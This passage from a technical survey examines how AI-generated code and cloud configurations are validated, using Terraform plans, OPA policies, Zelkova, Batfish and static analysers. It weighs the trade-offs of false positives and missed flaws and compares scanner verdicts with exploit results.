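The default value might be true, while a separate settings file for production changes it to false. A scanner that reads only the default would pass the launch configuration. The command `terraform plan` fills in the variables, expands the modules, compares the result with what already exists and lists the changes Terraform would make. In that list, `encrypted` is false. Palo Alto Networks' version of the encryption rule covers both Terraform files, which are available earlier, and plans, which are closer to what will happen.

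Computing a plan requires access to the cloud account and can run code. In Terraform, an external data source runs a program that the configuration specifies while the plan is being computed. A pipeline should therefore scan a generated file before computing its plan, and compute the plan in an isolated environment with few permissions.

The plan lacks some values because AWS assigns them only when it creates a resource. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) mentions access policies that must include the identifiers of other resources in the same project. A validator's response to an unknown value depends on how the rule is written, as the next example shows.

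### An organisation's own rules

Scanners come with rules that suit most customers, but they can't know which system images a particular company has approved. Companies write such requirements as policy code, short programs that a pipeline runs against each proposed change. Khan and colleagues use Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general policy engine with its own language, Rego. The following policy takes a Terraform plan as input and requires both an encrypted disk and an approved image:

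```rego
package launch

import rego.v1

approved_images := {"ami-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"}

deny contains msg if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
    item.type == "aws_launch_configuration"
    settings := item.change.after
    settings != null
    not settings.root_block_device[0].encrypted
    msg := sprintf("%s: disk not encrypted", [item.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
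    item.type == "aws_launch_configuration"
    settings := item.change.after
    settings != null
    not settings.image_id in approved_images
    msg := sprintf("%s: image not approved", [item.address])
}
```

Each `deny` rule checks the launch configurations in the planned changes and adds a message if all the rule's conditions hold. The gate blocks the change if there is any message. For the original file, OPA returns one message, about the disk. The line `settings != null` exempts deletions. Without it, the policy would block a team from removing an unencrypted launch configuration.

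In Rego, `not` succeeds when a value is false or missing, so the second rule blocks the change if the plan doesn't yet contain the image's identifier. A rule that denied only images on a forbidden list would let an unknown image pass. For generated configurations, it is safer to require known good values than to forbid known bad ones, although this produces more false alarms.

OPA runs whatever the organisation wrote, including its mistakes. The policy above checks only the main disk, so an unencrypted additional disk would pass.

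### Trial deployment

Creating the resources in a test account can reveal problems that a plan can't. This isn't static validation as the term has been used so far, but many pipelines for generated configurations include it as the next layer. IaCGen, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, checks each template's format, then checks its schema with cfn-lint, and finally deploys it on AWS. If a stage fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

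The researchers tested it on 153 tasks involving 58 AWS services. Of the syntactically correct templates generated, 42.7 percent failed to deploy. On average, the six models produced a deployable template on the first attempt in about a quarter of cases and within 15 attempts in about three quarters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The most common error, at nearly 15 percent of the total, was a parameter without a value, often the name of a login key or a network. The models seem to have generated templates for users who already had these things and would fill in the names. The test account was empty, so the deployment failed, but a company with an existing network might have needed to add only one line to the same template.

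Templates written by people fare no better under these conditions. To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected templates from AWS's documentation and public repositories. Of the 465 that passed cfn-lint, only 200 deployed, a failure rate of 57 percent. Many referred to outdated values or to resources defined elsewhere. The comparison with the generated templates is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that configurations in general, not just generated ones, can pass schema validation and still fail to deploy.

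A successful deployment is also poor evidence of security. The launch configuration with the unencrypted disk would deploy without an error, because the disk works whether or not it is encrypted. When Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov on the templates their system had produced, the templates passed 75.3 percent of the individual checks on average. Only 8.4 percent of the templates to which at least one check applied passed every check. The other 91.6 percent were not necessarily dangerous, since a template with a dozen checks would be counted among them if it failed just one.

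The trial deployment also carries risk. Hase and colleagues warn that public clouds typically offer no isolated test environment, so a template that opens a database to the internet does so even during the test. They recommend resolving the scanner's findings before any deployment. Khan and colleagues partly avoid the problem by deploying first to LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on the developer's machine, and then to short-lived cloud accounts. Feedback from deployment helped their system produce working configurations. Without that feedback, the system's score on a benchmark of 458 Terraform tasks fell from 74 to 57.

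### The check when the request arrives

These layers check only changes that go through the pipeline. An engineer who edits a setting by hand in the AWS console bypasses them, and so does an AI agent with its own credentials. The last chance to check such a change is when the cloud or cluster receives the request.

In Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, an admission controller examines each request before the cluster stores the new object. It can reject or change the request, and OPA can supply the rules. The controller receives the final values, so variables and modules no longer cause uncertainty.

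AWS has comparable controls for an entire account. One setting encrypts every new disk in a region, whatever the launch configuration contains. When it is on, the CKV_AWS_8 finding is a false alarm because the servers' disks are encrypted anyway. None of the earlier layers would reveal this unless someone gave the validator information about the account.

A check at this point comes late, so a rejection may leave a deployment half finished. It also usually handles one request at a time, so it can approve a public server and later approve the firewall rule that exposes it, unless its rules also check existing resources.

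### Reasoning about every possible request

Access policies are the hardest case for rules that match attributes. An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* reports that some customers search their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that lets everyone in. The paper calls these checks helpful but unsound, because they don't fully account for what the statements mean.

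A small example shows the problem. The invoice application stores its PDF files in a bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3 service. The security team has three attribute rules. The bucket must be encrypted, a statement that applies to everyone must have a condition, and no condition may contain `0.0.0.0/0`. The bucket is encrypted, and a model writes this statement for it:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
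  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*",
  "Condition": {
    "IpAddress": {
      "aws:SourceIp": ["0.0.0.0/1", "128.0.0.0/1"]
    }
  }
}
```

All three rules pass, but anyone can download the invoices. The number after the slash is how many leading bits an address must share with the one given, so the first range contains every address that begins with the bit 0, and the second contains every address that begins with the bit 1. Together they cover every internet address in the older IPv4 format. A model could plausibly produce this pair after a scanner flagged `0.0.0.0/0`.

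Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues built, translates a policy into a logical formula. For this statement, the formula amounts to:

```
allowed(request) =
    action is "s3:GetObject"
    and resource begins with "invoices/"
    and (first bit of address is 0 or first bit of address is 1)
```

The team wants only its office network, 192.0.2.0/24, to have access, so the tool uses an SMT solver to look for a request that satisfies the formula but comes from outside that network. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes such solvers as programs that prove or disprove formulas over data such as text, dates and internet addresses. Here the solver can return a request for `invoices/1043.pdf` from 198.51.100.7. If the policy had listed only the office network, the solver would have proved that no such request exists, without trying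 each of the roughly four billion addresses.

Users of Zelkova don't have to write formulas. They can express a requirement as a second policy that marks the limit of acceptable access, and the tool checks whether the first policy ever allows something that the second doesn't:

```
for every request:
    if the written policy allows it, the limit policy allows it
```

Backes and colleagues demonstrate the comparison on files for a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everyone read the whole folder but denies students the answers. The second policy allows everything the first does and keeps the answers from students, as intended, but it also lets anyone who isn't a student read the answers.

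The theorem that rules out a perfect validator for programs doesn't apply here, because the policy language has no loops, so every computation ends. Checking a policy can still take very long in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova resolved 99 percent of queries about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a gate, and AWS uses it as one. According to SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, Zelkova is the basis of S3 Block Public Access, which prevents customers from accidentally making their buckets public.

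A feature like this needs a definition of "public" that works without customer input. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains the one AWS uses. The tool extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted, which should be a limited number, and treats the policy as public if it grants access to anyone else. This definition works badly for internet addresses because an ordinary office network can contain hundreds of them, and if each counts as a separate trusted party, a harmless policy may look public.

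IAM Access Analyzer, another AWS service built on Zelkova, produces a compact summary of the access that a policy grants, as HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020) describes. The customer reads who has access and decides whether that is right, so they don't need to state a requirement in advance. For generated policies, this brings back human review, which helps only if someone reads the summary.

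Zelkova's proof covers only the property checked and the policy supplied. A bucket that hosts a public website should be public, and a private bucket is still unsafe if an attacker can take over an account with access to it. Such an attack can take several steps. For instance, a user with few rights might change a program that runs with more rights, then use it to read invoices in a private bucket. Shevrin (2023) built a logical model of AWS permissions to search for these sequences. The search found attacks of up to five steps in under a minute in accounts with hundreds of resources.

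### Reasoning about networks

Network configurations raise the same difficulty because each router has its own file, and a packet's route depends on how all the routers exchange information. A line that accepts every route from a neighbouring network may be harmless or open a path into an internal network, depending on lines in other files.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, introduced Batfish in 2015. Batfish works out the combined effect of configuration files before anyone applies them. It computes how each router would forward traffic, then searches for packets that violate a requirement. In *Proactive Network Configuration Validation with Batfish*, by Fogel, Millstein and colleagues, the requirement is that a group of internal addresses should be reachable from one neighbouring network, C, but not from another, P. If the configuration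 breaks the requirement, Batfish gives the engineer a specific packet that would get through, which is easier to investigate than a warning about a suspicious line.

The original version was a research prototype. Later techniques made it about a thousand times faster, so it can analyse networks with thousands of devices within minutes (Brown, Fogel and Halperin, 2023).

Batfish's answer still depends on the situation it simulates. In *Simplifying Network Configuration*, Beckett argues that simulation can't cover every message that outside networks might send or every combination of broken links. For example, a network may keep P out while all its links work but let P in when one fails and traffic takes another route. Beckett presents a different tool, Minesweeper, which represents the network as logic to cover such cases.

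### Generated firewall rules

*PACE*, by Samdaliri and Yao, applies similar ideas directly to model output. It addresses the delay between detecting an attack and blocking it, much of which comes from people writing and checking firewall rules. A language model receives a description of the suspicious activity and proposes a rule, such as dropping traffic on port 22 for the address 203.0.113.45. A verifier checks the rule before the firewall enforces it and sends any violations back to the model.

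The verifier first compares the rule with what it has on record about the system. The prototype counts violations in five categories: blocking an essential port, blocking an essential service, blocking an address used for administration, using a wildcard, and contradicting an existing block on a malicious network. The rule must then satisfy five conditions, or invariants:

- no rule blocks an essential service
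- no two rules conflict
- every packet gets exactly one verdict
- chains of rules that depend on each other have a limited length
- an earlier verified version exists to which the system can return

Samdaliri and Yao had ChatGPT-5 generate 1,000 rules, and 963 passed every check on the first attempt. Of the rest, 23 failed the comparison with the system record and only 14 more failed on chain length. This suggests that overlong chains were not the main cause of the rejections, although the paper says they were.

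The 963 rules are consistent with the recorded facts and with the invariants, but the experiment didn't test whether they would stop an attack. The researchers haven't yet built the part that enforces the rules. Most of the checks protect legitimate traffic, and few guard against letting an attacker in. A rule could pass even if the model confused two digits and blocked a harmless address instead of the attacker's. A rule that allowed traffic from an attacker could also pass if the attacker's network wasn't yet on the list of malicious ones.

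Samdaliri and Yao also argue that rule sets that pass separately remain safe when combined, so adding a rule doesn't require rechecking the whole firewall. Their proof assumes that conflicts are transitive, meaning that if rule A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, then A conflicts with C. But conflicts between firewall rules aren't transitive, because two identical rules that allow a connection both conflict with a rule that drops it, but not with each other. One set can therefore allow a connection while another drops it at the same priority, and each will pass on its own. A gate based on this design should check every new rule together with the rules already in force.

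## How strict should the gate be?

A team can make almost any gate stricter by turning on more rules or by blocking lower-severity findings. The gate then stops more insecure outputs, but it also stops more outputs that are secure. The best setting depends on how often the model writes insecure code and on how much harm each error does, whether that is passing an insecure output or blocking a secure one.

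### The cost of each error

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all outputs, a share b × r is insecure and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is secure and flagged. The chance that a flagged output is insecure, which is the precision, follows directly:

```
precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

Now let M be the cost of a miss, compared with fixing the flaw at the gate, and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of the gate's errors per output is:

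```
cost = b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × A
```

Suppose a model writes 1,000 files, of which 50 are insecure, and a team has to choose between two gates with these invented rates:

| | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 2% |
| Insecure files caught | 45 | 25 |
| Insecure files missed | 5 | 25 |
| False alarms | 285 | 19 |
| Precision | 14% | 57% |

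The strict gate avoids 20 misses but causes 266 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm (266 / 20 = 13.3). This threshold falls to about 3 if 20 percent of the files are insecure and rises to about 69 if 1 percent are. A team that switches to a model that generates fewer insecure files may therefore have reason to relax its gate.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes reviewing each alarm from its in-house analyser. Of the 433 alarms in the study, 328 were false. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the threshold of 13.3 false alarms would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A leak of customers' invoices would do far more harm than losing that time, which seems to settle the matter in favour of the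 strict gate.

M is an average over all missed files, including many that attackers will never reach. If only one miss in 100 leads to harm, that harm must be equivalent to more than about 330 hours of work to justify the strict gate. The calculation also assumes that someone acts on every correct finding. About six in seven findings from the strict gate are false, so developers may start dismissing them without checking them properly. If they wrongly dismiss 20 of the 45 correct ones, the strict gate stops no more flaws than the lenient one but still produces the extra alarms.

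### How Google and Facebook kept developers reading

Large software companies faced this problem long before language models wrote much code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, which searches Java programs for common bugs. From 2006, the tool scanned Google's code every night, but few developers opened the dashboard with the results. During a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed only 640, since many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, but false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

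Google's later system, Tricorder, also comments on changes under review, but it limits "effective false positives", which are findings that lead to no positive action from the developer who sees them. A correct warning counts as one if the developer misunderstands and ignores it, while a mistaken warning that prompts a useful clean-up does not. The limit for checks shown in code review is 10 percent. People can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each finding, and if the "Not useful" ratio for an analyser goes above 10 percent, the Tricorder team disables it until its authors improve it. The article's first author chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", although other companies arrived at similar limits. Google puts the overall rate just below 5 percent.

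The limit applies to the share of findings that are false positives, so it resembles a requirement of 90 percent precision, not a false positive rate of 10 percent. The lenient gate in the example has a precision of 57 percent, so it would fail. To reach 90 percent with the same recall, it could flag only about 3 of the 950 secure files. The limit also doesn't count misses, so a check that finds very little can easily meet it.

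A check's position in the pipeline also matters, because each earlier check lowers the base rate for the next. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74 percent of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those found in merged code. Testing and review had probably caught the more serious errors by then, according to the article.

At Facebook, a low rate of false alarms wasn't enough to get developers to fix what an analyser found. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its analyser Infer overnight, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20 percent of findings were false alarms, yet developers fixed almost none. When Infer instead commented on changes during code review, with the same analysis and the same false positive rate, developers fixed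 more than 70 percent. The comments reached them while they still had the code they had just written in mind.

Facebook tolerated more false alarms for security flaws and changed who had to read them. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sends findings on a code change to the on-call security engineer, who comments on the change if necessary. Zoncolan detected 43.3 percent of the company's severe security bugs. Facebook's engineers made no claim about its recall, because nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered. They tracked what share of findings led to action (above 80 percent) and how many bugs came to light in other ways (about 11).

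### Choosing which findings block

A gate doesn't have to treat all rules alike. Let q be the share of a rule's findings that are correct. Blocking on that rule is worthwhile if:

```
q × M > (1 − q) × A
```

Suppose a rule for command injection is right about only 5 percent of the code it flags, but a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 if the flagged code is allowed through and 0.95 if it is blocked, so the rule should block. Suppose another rule, for weak random numbers, is right 30 percent of the time and a miss does as much harm as two false alarms. The expected harm is then 0.6 for allowing the code and 0.7 for blocking it, so the rule should only warn.

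A rule's severity grade is a rough estimate of M, and its confidence grade is a rough estimate of q. The calculation uses both, so a cut-off based on only one grade is incomplete. A gate that blocked only high-confidence findings would let the command injection through. A severity cut-off would handle both of these rules correctly, but a rule's author assigns its severity grade without knowing where the code will run.

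Downgrading a rule to a warning only helps if someone reads the warning. Google found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so its Java and C++ compilers no longer show any. Checks at Google either break the build or appear in code review, and those that break the build must never stop correct code. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) describes how a security engineer examines the first results of each new security rule, and only rules that are precise enough go on to run on every code change.

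Another control is to report findings only on changed lines. Google usually does this, which spares developers a long list of old problems in code that works. But a change can break a line it doesn't touch. In an example from Google's engineers, a line that calculates a hash from a 64-bit number stops working when a developer changes the number's type to 32 bits elsewhere. A similar security problem arises when a model connects a public page to an old internal function that has an SQL injection vulnerability no outsider could reach before. Infer's approach is safer here because it compares the findings before and after a change and reports new ones wherever they are. The choice makes no difference for a file that a model writes from scratch.

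Suppressions let developers dismiss findings they have checked, but they can also hide a faulty rule. Google once allowed each developer to hide the results of particular checkers. When it removed the option, developers' complaints led its engineers to several bugs. One C++ checker, for example, also ran on Objective-C files and produced useless results. Google now allows results to be hidden only for whole projects. For generated code, it also makes sense to keep the list of exceptions in a file that the model can't edit.

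### Combining validators

Teams often run two validators and flag a file if either reports something. This raises recall and the number of false alarms, whereas flagging a file only when both validators report something lowers recall and the number of false alarms. The size of these effects depends on how much the tools' errors overlap.

Suppose two validators each have a recall of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, and their errors are independent. Both miss an insecure file in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of cases, so a gate that blocks any file flagged by either validator catches 84 percent of insecure files. Both pass a secure file in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases, so the same gate wrongly blocks 19 percent of secure files. If the gate blocks only files that both validators flag, recall falls to 36 percent and the false positive rate to 1 percent.

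Now suppose the tools share most of their rules, so that 27 of the 30 insecure files each one catches, and 85 of its 95 false alarms, are the same. For the 1,000 files from before, the results are:

| | Caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Either, independent errors | 42 | about 180 | 19% |
| Both, independent errors | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
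| Either, shared rules | 33 | 105 | 24% |
| Both, shared rules | 27 | 85 | 24% |

When the two tools share rules, the second catches only three more issues, and a finding from both is no more likely to be correct than a finding from one.

Tools with no rules in common can still miss the same flaws. Suppose 10 of the 50 insecure files lack an authorization check, neither tool has a rule for that, and each tool catches 30 of the other 40. Even if their errors on those 40 are independent, the pair catches 37 or 38 files, instead of the 42 expected if their errors were independent across all 50. A third tool that also lacks an authorization rule could not bring the total above 40.

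### Letting a model filter the findings

A team can also keep the validator strict and have a language model discard the findings it classifies as false. Suppose this filter removed 90 percent of the strict gate's false alarms and 10 percent of its correct findings. The gate would then catch 40 or 41 of the 50 insecure files with 28 or 29 false alarms, which is much better than the lenient gate's 25 catches and 19 false alarms. Adding the filter to the strict gate would be worthwhile unless missing one insecure file was worse than 57 false alarms.

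In the Tencent study, a model's review took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents per alarm. The most effective technique combined a model with static analysis and removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms, with what Du and colleagues call high recall. Their data covered null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero, and checking for these is a narrower task than judging whether a web application is secure. The number of correct findings a filter discards matters more than what it costs to run.

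ZeroFalse, a system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, takes each CodeQL finding and collects the data's path from source to sink, along with the code on that path. It adds 10 to 20 rules for that type of weakness, covering risky patterns, safe patterns and operations that people often mistake for sanitizers. A model then classifies the finding as a real vulnerability or a false alarm.

The published scores are easy to misread because they treat a false alarm as the thing to be detected. "Recall" is therefore the share of false alarms removed, and low "precision" means that the filter discarded real vulnerabilities. The researchers tested ten models on 58 findings from seven open-source Java projects, 35 of them false and 23 real. Converted into counts, the scores of four models are:

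| Model | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real findings lost (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | about 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5's result is impressive, but it rests on only 23 real findings. A filter that loses one in eight real findings over the long run could still lose none of 23 by luck. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real findings, so the test is less varied than its size suggests. The researchers also counted a finding as real only if it matched the published fix for a known vulnerability, so a filter would get credit for discarding a genuine but unreported flaw.

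Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest running an aggressive filter first and a more careful one afterwards. This saves money, but it has the same limit as CodeShield's two stages. With gpt-oss-20b as the first filter, about five of the 23 vulnerabilities would be discarded before reaching the more careful one.

Harder code gives more reason for caution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

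In one of the study's examples, a sound driver has a list with room for 16 items. The driver checks that a user-supplied number is not above 16, then writes entries up to that number. A negative number also passes the check, and it can turn into 17 when the driver copies it from a 64-bit variable into a 32-bit one. The driver then writes past the end of the list. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed the warning about this code.

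In Li and colleagues' own system, EVIDENT, the model instead writes a small C program that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and a conventional analyser determines whether the error can occur in it. EVIDENT discards the warning only if the analyser rules the error out. The model's program could still hide a bug, for instance by restricting the user's number to values between 0 and 16. To prevent this, EVIDENT has the analyser consider every value that the number's type allows, and checks that the program follows the data path in the original warning.

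With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and lost none of the 40 bugs. This is encouraging, but EVIDENT could still lose a bug, because its checks don't prove that the small program preserves every way of triggering one. The filters that let the model decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because the test had four false alarms for every bug. They removed at most two more false alarms than EVIDENT for each bug they lost. At Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, that saves at most 40 minutes of review per lost bug.

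### Filtering generated rules at AWS

A model can also review the rules before they produce any findings. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services does this for rules that detect attacks in web traffic. These rules examine requests instead of code, but they involve the same trade-off. AWS prioritizes precision because a false alarm marks an ordinary user as an attacker.

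For each known vulnerability, a model writes five candidate rules and can revise each up to five times. It also generates ten test requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and a rule has to classify at least eight correctly. This threshold is a weak test for false alarms, since a rule can flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass.

AWS therefore added a confidence check. A model estimates how likely the rule is to miss some of the malicious requests, and how likely it is to match something that merely tends to accompany the attack. If the first estimate is above 50 percent or the second is above 30 percent, the model's explanation goes into the next attempt. Asking about these specific faults worked better than asking the model that wrote a rule how confident it was in the rule. Its answers were always between 70 and 90 percent and didn't separate good rules from bad ones.

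Garg and colleagues generated rules for 50 vulnerabilities with and without the new check. The check reduced the number of false-positive rules by 67 percent, and the number of true-positive rules stayed the same. Some detection could still have been lost, because the comparison counts rules rather than the attacks they detect. A revised rule might still count as a true positive while matching fewer variants of the attack. The version without the check also received no feedback beyond its test score, so some of the improvement may come from better revisions rather than filtering.

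The evidence for the check's accuracy is also limited. In a test on 100 rules, it ranked a good rule above a bad one 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers counted a rule as good if most of the internet addresses it matched had a bad reputation, which is only indirect evidence that it detects the right attack. Models from the same family wrote and judged the rules, which may bias the judgments in the rules' favour. AWS still has security engineers review every rule that passes the automatic stages.

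### A gate for coding agents at GitHub

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes on a programming task and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change for people to review. *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (GitHub, October 2025) announced that validators now run on the agent's work. CodeQL scans the new code, a secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys, and GitHub checks newly added software packages against its database of known vulnerabilities. According to GitHub, the package check covers only malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical, so a package with a Medium vulnerability passes.

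If a tool finds a problem, the agent tries to resolve it before completing the pull request, and a log records the analysis and what the agent did. GitHub doesn't say in its documentation that unresolved findings block the pull request, so they may still reach the reviewer. The agent can't approve or merge its own work, and the person who assigned the task can't approve it either. The pull request must also pass any checks the repository requires, so a team that wants a blocking gate can add one as a required check.

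Because the agent handles findings first, a false alarm takes up little of a developer's time. This favours strict settings, although a model may also change sound code in response to a false alarm. Scanning also takes time, and GitHub lets administrators switch off individual tools, for example when CodeQL takes too long on a project (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI Codex, and switched them on by default (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub says the checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. The announcement doesn't say how many false alarms there were or how many flaws reached a pull request undetected, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the gate's precision or recall.

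## How often is flagged code exploitable, and passed code safe?

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce and colleagues, one of the first studies of how secure generated code is, tested GitHub Copilot on security-relevant tasks. Many researchers since then have relied on CodeQL alone to identify insecure programs. *The Language of Security* (2026), for example, labels a snippet vulnerable if CodeQL detects at least one weakness in it. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies of generated code that leading software engineering journals and conferences published in 2025. Eight used static analysis tools, and in four of those, nobody inspected the code by hand.

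The pass rates in such studies are only as reliable as the validator's verdicts, which several groups have compared with exploits, security tests or human review.

### Checking verdicts with exploits

Yu and colleagues compared scanner findings with exploit results on 28,984 generated programs. Their 145 tasks come from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they took the last version of the project before the fix, removed the vulnerable code, and asked six language models to write it again from a description that mentioned no attack. They ran an exploit against each program that passed the functional tests, and scanned the same programs with CodeQL and Joern, which both trace data through code. The queries searched only for the task's type of weakness, and a finding counted only if the data's path went through the newly written code.

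| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| Passed | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| Total | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

Precision was 87 percent and recall 60 percent. Of the programs that passed, 63 percent (8,778 of 13,916) were exploitable.

The exploits succeeded against 76 percent of all the programs, 87 percent of those that were flagged, and 63 percent of those that passed. The verdicts therefore carried some information, but the precision was high largely because most of the programs were exploitable. Even a program that passed was more likely than not to be exploitable.

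The base rate is this high because Yu and colleagues chose only tasks where a human programmer had already made a security mistake at the same point in the code, and the rest of the project was still in its vulnerable state. Most code that a model writes is less prone to such mistakes. If only 10 percent of the programs had been insecure, with the same recall and false positive rate, about 6 percent of the passed programs and only about 20 percent of the flagged ones would have been exploitable. The 63 percent is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary project. The recall is more useful elsewhere, although it too depends on which weaknesses occur.

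The number of programs also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Each model attempted the same 145 tasks three times under 19 different conditions, and 67 of those tasks come from six projects.

The 1,901 flagged programs that resisted the exploit are harder to interpret. They make up 27 percent of all the programs that resisted it. In the tests with exploit variants, 7.3 percent of the programs that had resisted the original exploit turned out to be vulnerable. Even if the validators had flagged all of these vulnerable programs, that would explain only about a quarter of the apparent false alarms. Most of the rest are probably real false alarms, though testing three variants per task can't prove it.

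The misses are more certain, because in each case an attack worked. Many involve code with a safeguard that doesn't work, such as an off-by-one bounds check that accepts a position just past the end of a list. In about 10 percent of the exploited programs, the model called a suitable safeguard from the project and the exploit succeeded anyway. A query that treats the presence of a safeguard as proof of safety will pass this code.

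This may be why the same queries did much better on code written by people. They missed 17 percent of the original vulnerable versions and flagged 13 percent of the repaired ones. On generated code, they missed 40 percent of the exploitable programs and flagged 27 percent of those on which the exploit failed. A team that tests its validator on historical vulnerabilities could therefore overestimate how well it works on generated code.

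Errors of this size also affect comparisons between methods. The study by Yu and colleagues mainly compared 13 ways of choosing which parts of a project to show a model, ranking them once by the validators' verdicts and once by the exploit results. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.56, which means that roughly 17 of the 78 possible pairs of methods were in opposite order. One of the methods that did well on the validators' verdicts was CodeGuarder, which gives the model general security knowledge from vulnerability databases. One that did well on the exploit results finds the path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation and shows the model the checks along it. The researchers conclude that judging by static analysis alone rewards code that merely contains defensive patterns.

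### The same validators on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues chose benchmarks on which they expected validators to behave differently. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs from three models, before any attempt to revise them, and compared the findings with each benchmark's own oracle. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench attacks a running web application, and RiskyPy uses a language model as a judge. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the model with the most working programs. The counts and the share for passed programs are calculated from the published percentages.

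| Benchmark | Insecure, all programs | Insecure, flagged programs | Insecure, passed programs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 215 of 347 (62.0%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 206 of 335 (61.5%) | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 68 of 166 (41.0%) | 22 of 57 (38.6%) | 46 of 109 (42.2%) | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 96 of 211 (45.5%) | 90 of 189 (47.6%) | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the validators flagged at most 5.6 percent of the insecure programs across the three models, because many of the tasks lead to weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern in the code. Programs that passed were insecure almost exactly as often as programs in general, so a pass was almost no evidence of safety.

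On BaxBench, flagged applications were exploitable slightly less often than the ones that passed, but the sample is too small to treat a finding as a good sign. Only 57 applications were flagged, so the true share of flagged applications that are exploitable could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 51 percent. The findings were uninformative because the most frequent one came from a Semgrep rule against servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from every network. BaxBench requires this address because its tests couldn't otherwise reach the application, so secure and insecure applications alike broke the rule. A team whose applications also have to listen on this address could switch the rule off and lose little. That would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help catch the 46 exploitable applications that passed.

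By contrast, the validators' recall on RiskyPy was almost 94 percent, but a high recall was to be expected because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. The validators caught nearly all the insecure programs because they flagged nearly every program, including 99 of the 115 secure ones (86 percent). A pass was still some evidence of security, since only 6 of the 22 passed programs were insecure, but most companies would soon abandon a gate that let through only one working program in ten.

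The results for the two Qwen models are similar, with one partial exception. On BaxBench, 68 percent of the flagged applications from Qwen2.5-72B were exploitable, compared with 61 percent of all its working applications.

The experiment covers only single-file Python programs. It leaves out CodeQL, which is too slow for the revision experiments, where the analysis had to run after every line a model wrote. The researchers acknowledge that more precise data-flow analysis could change the results.

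### Correct totals from wrong verdicts

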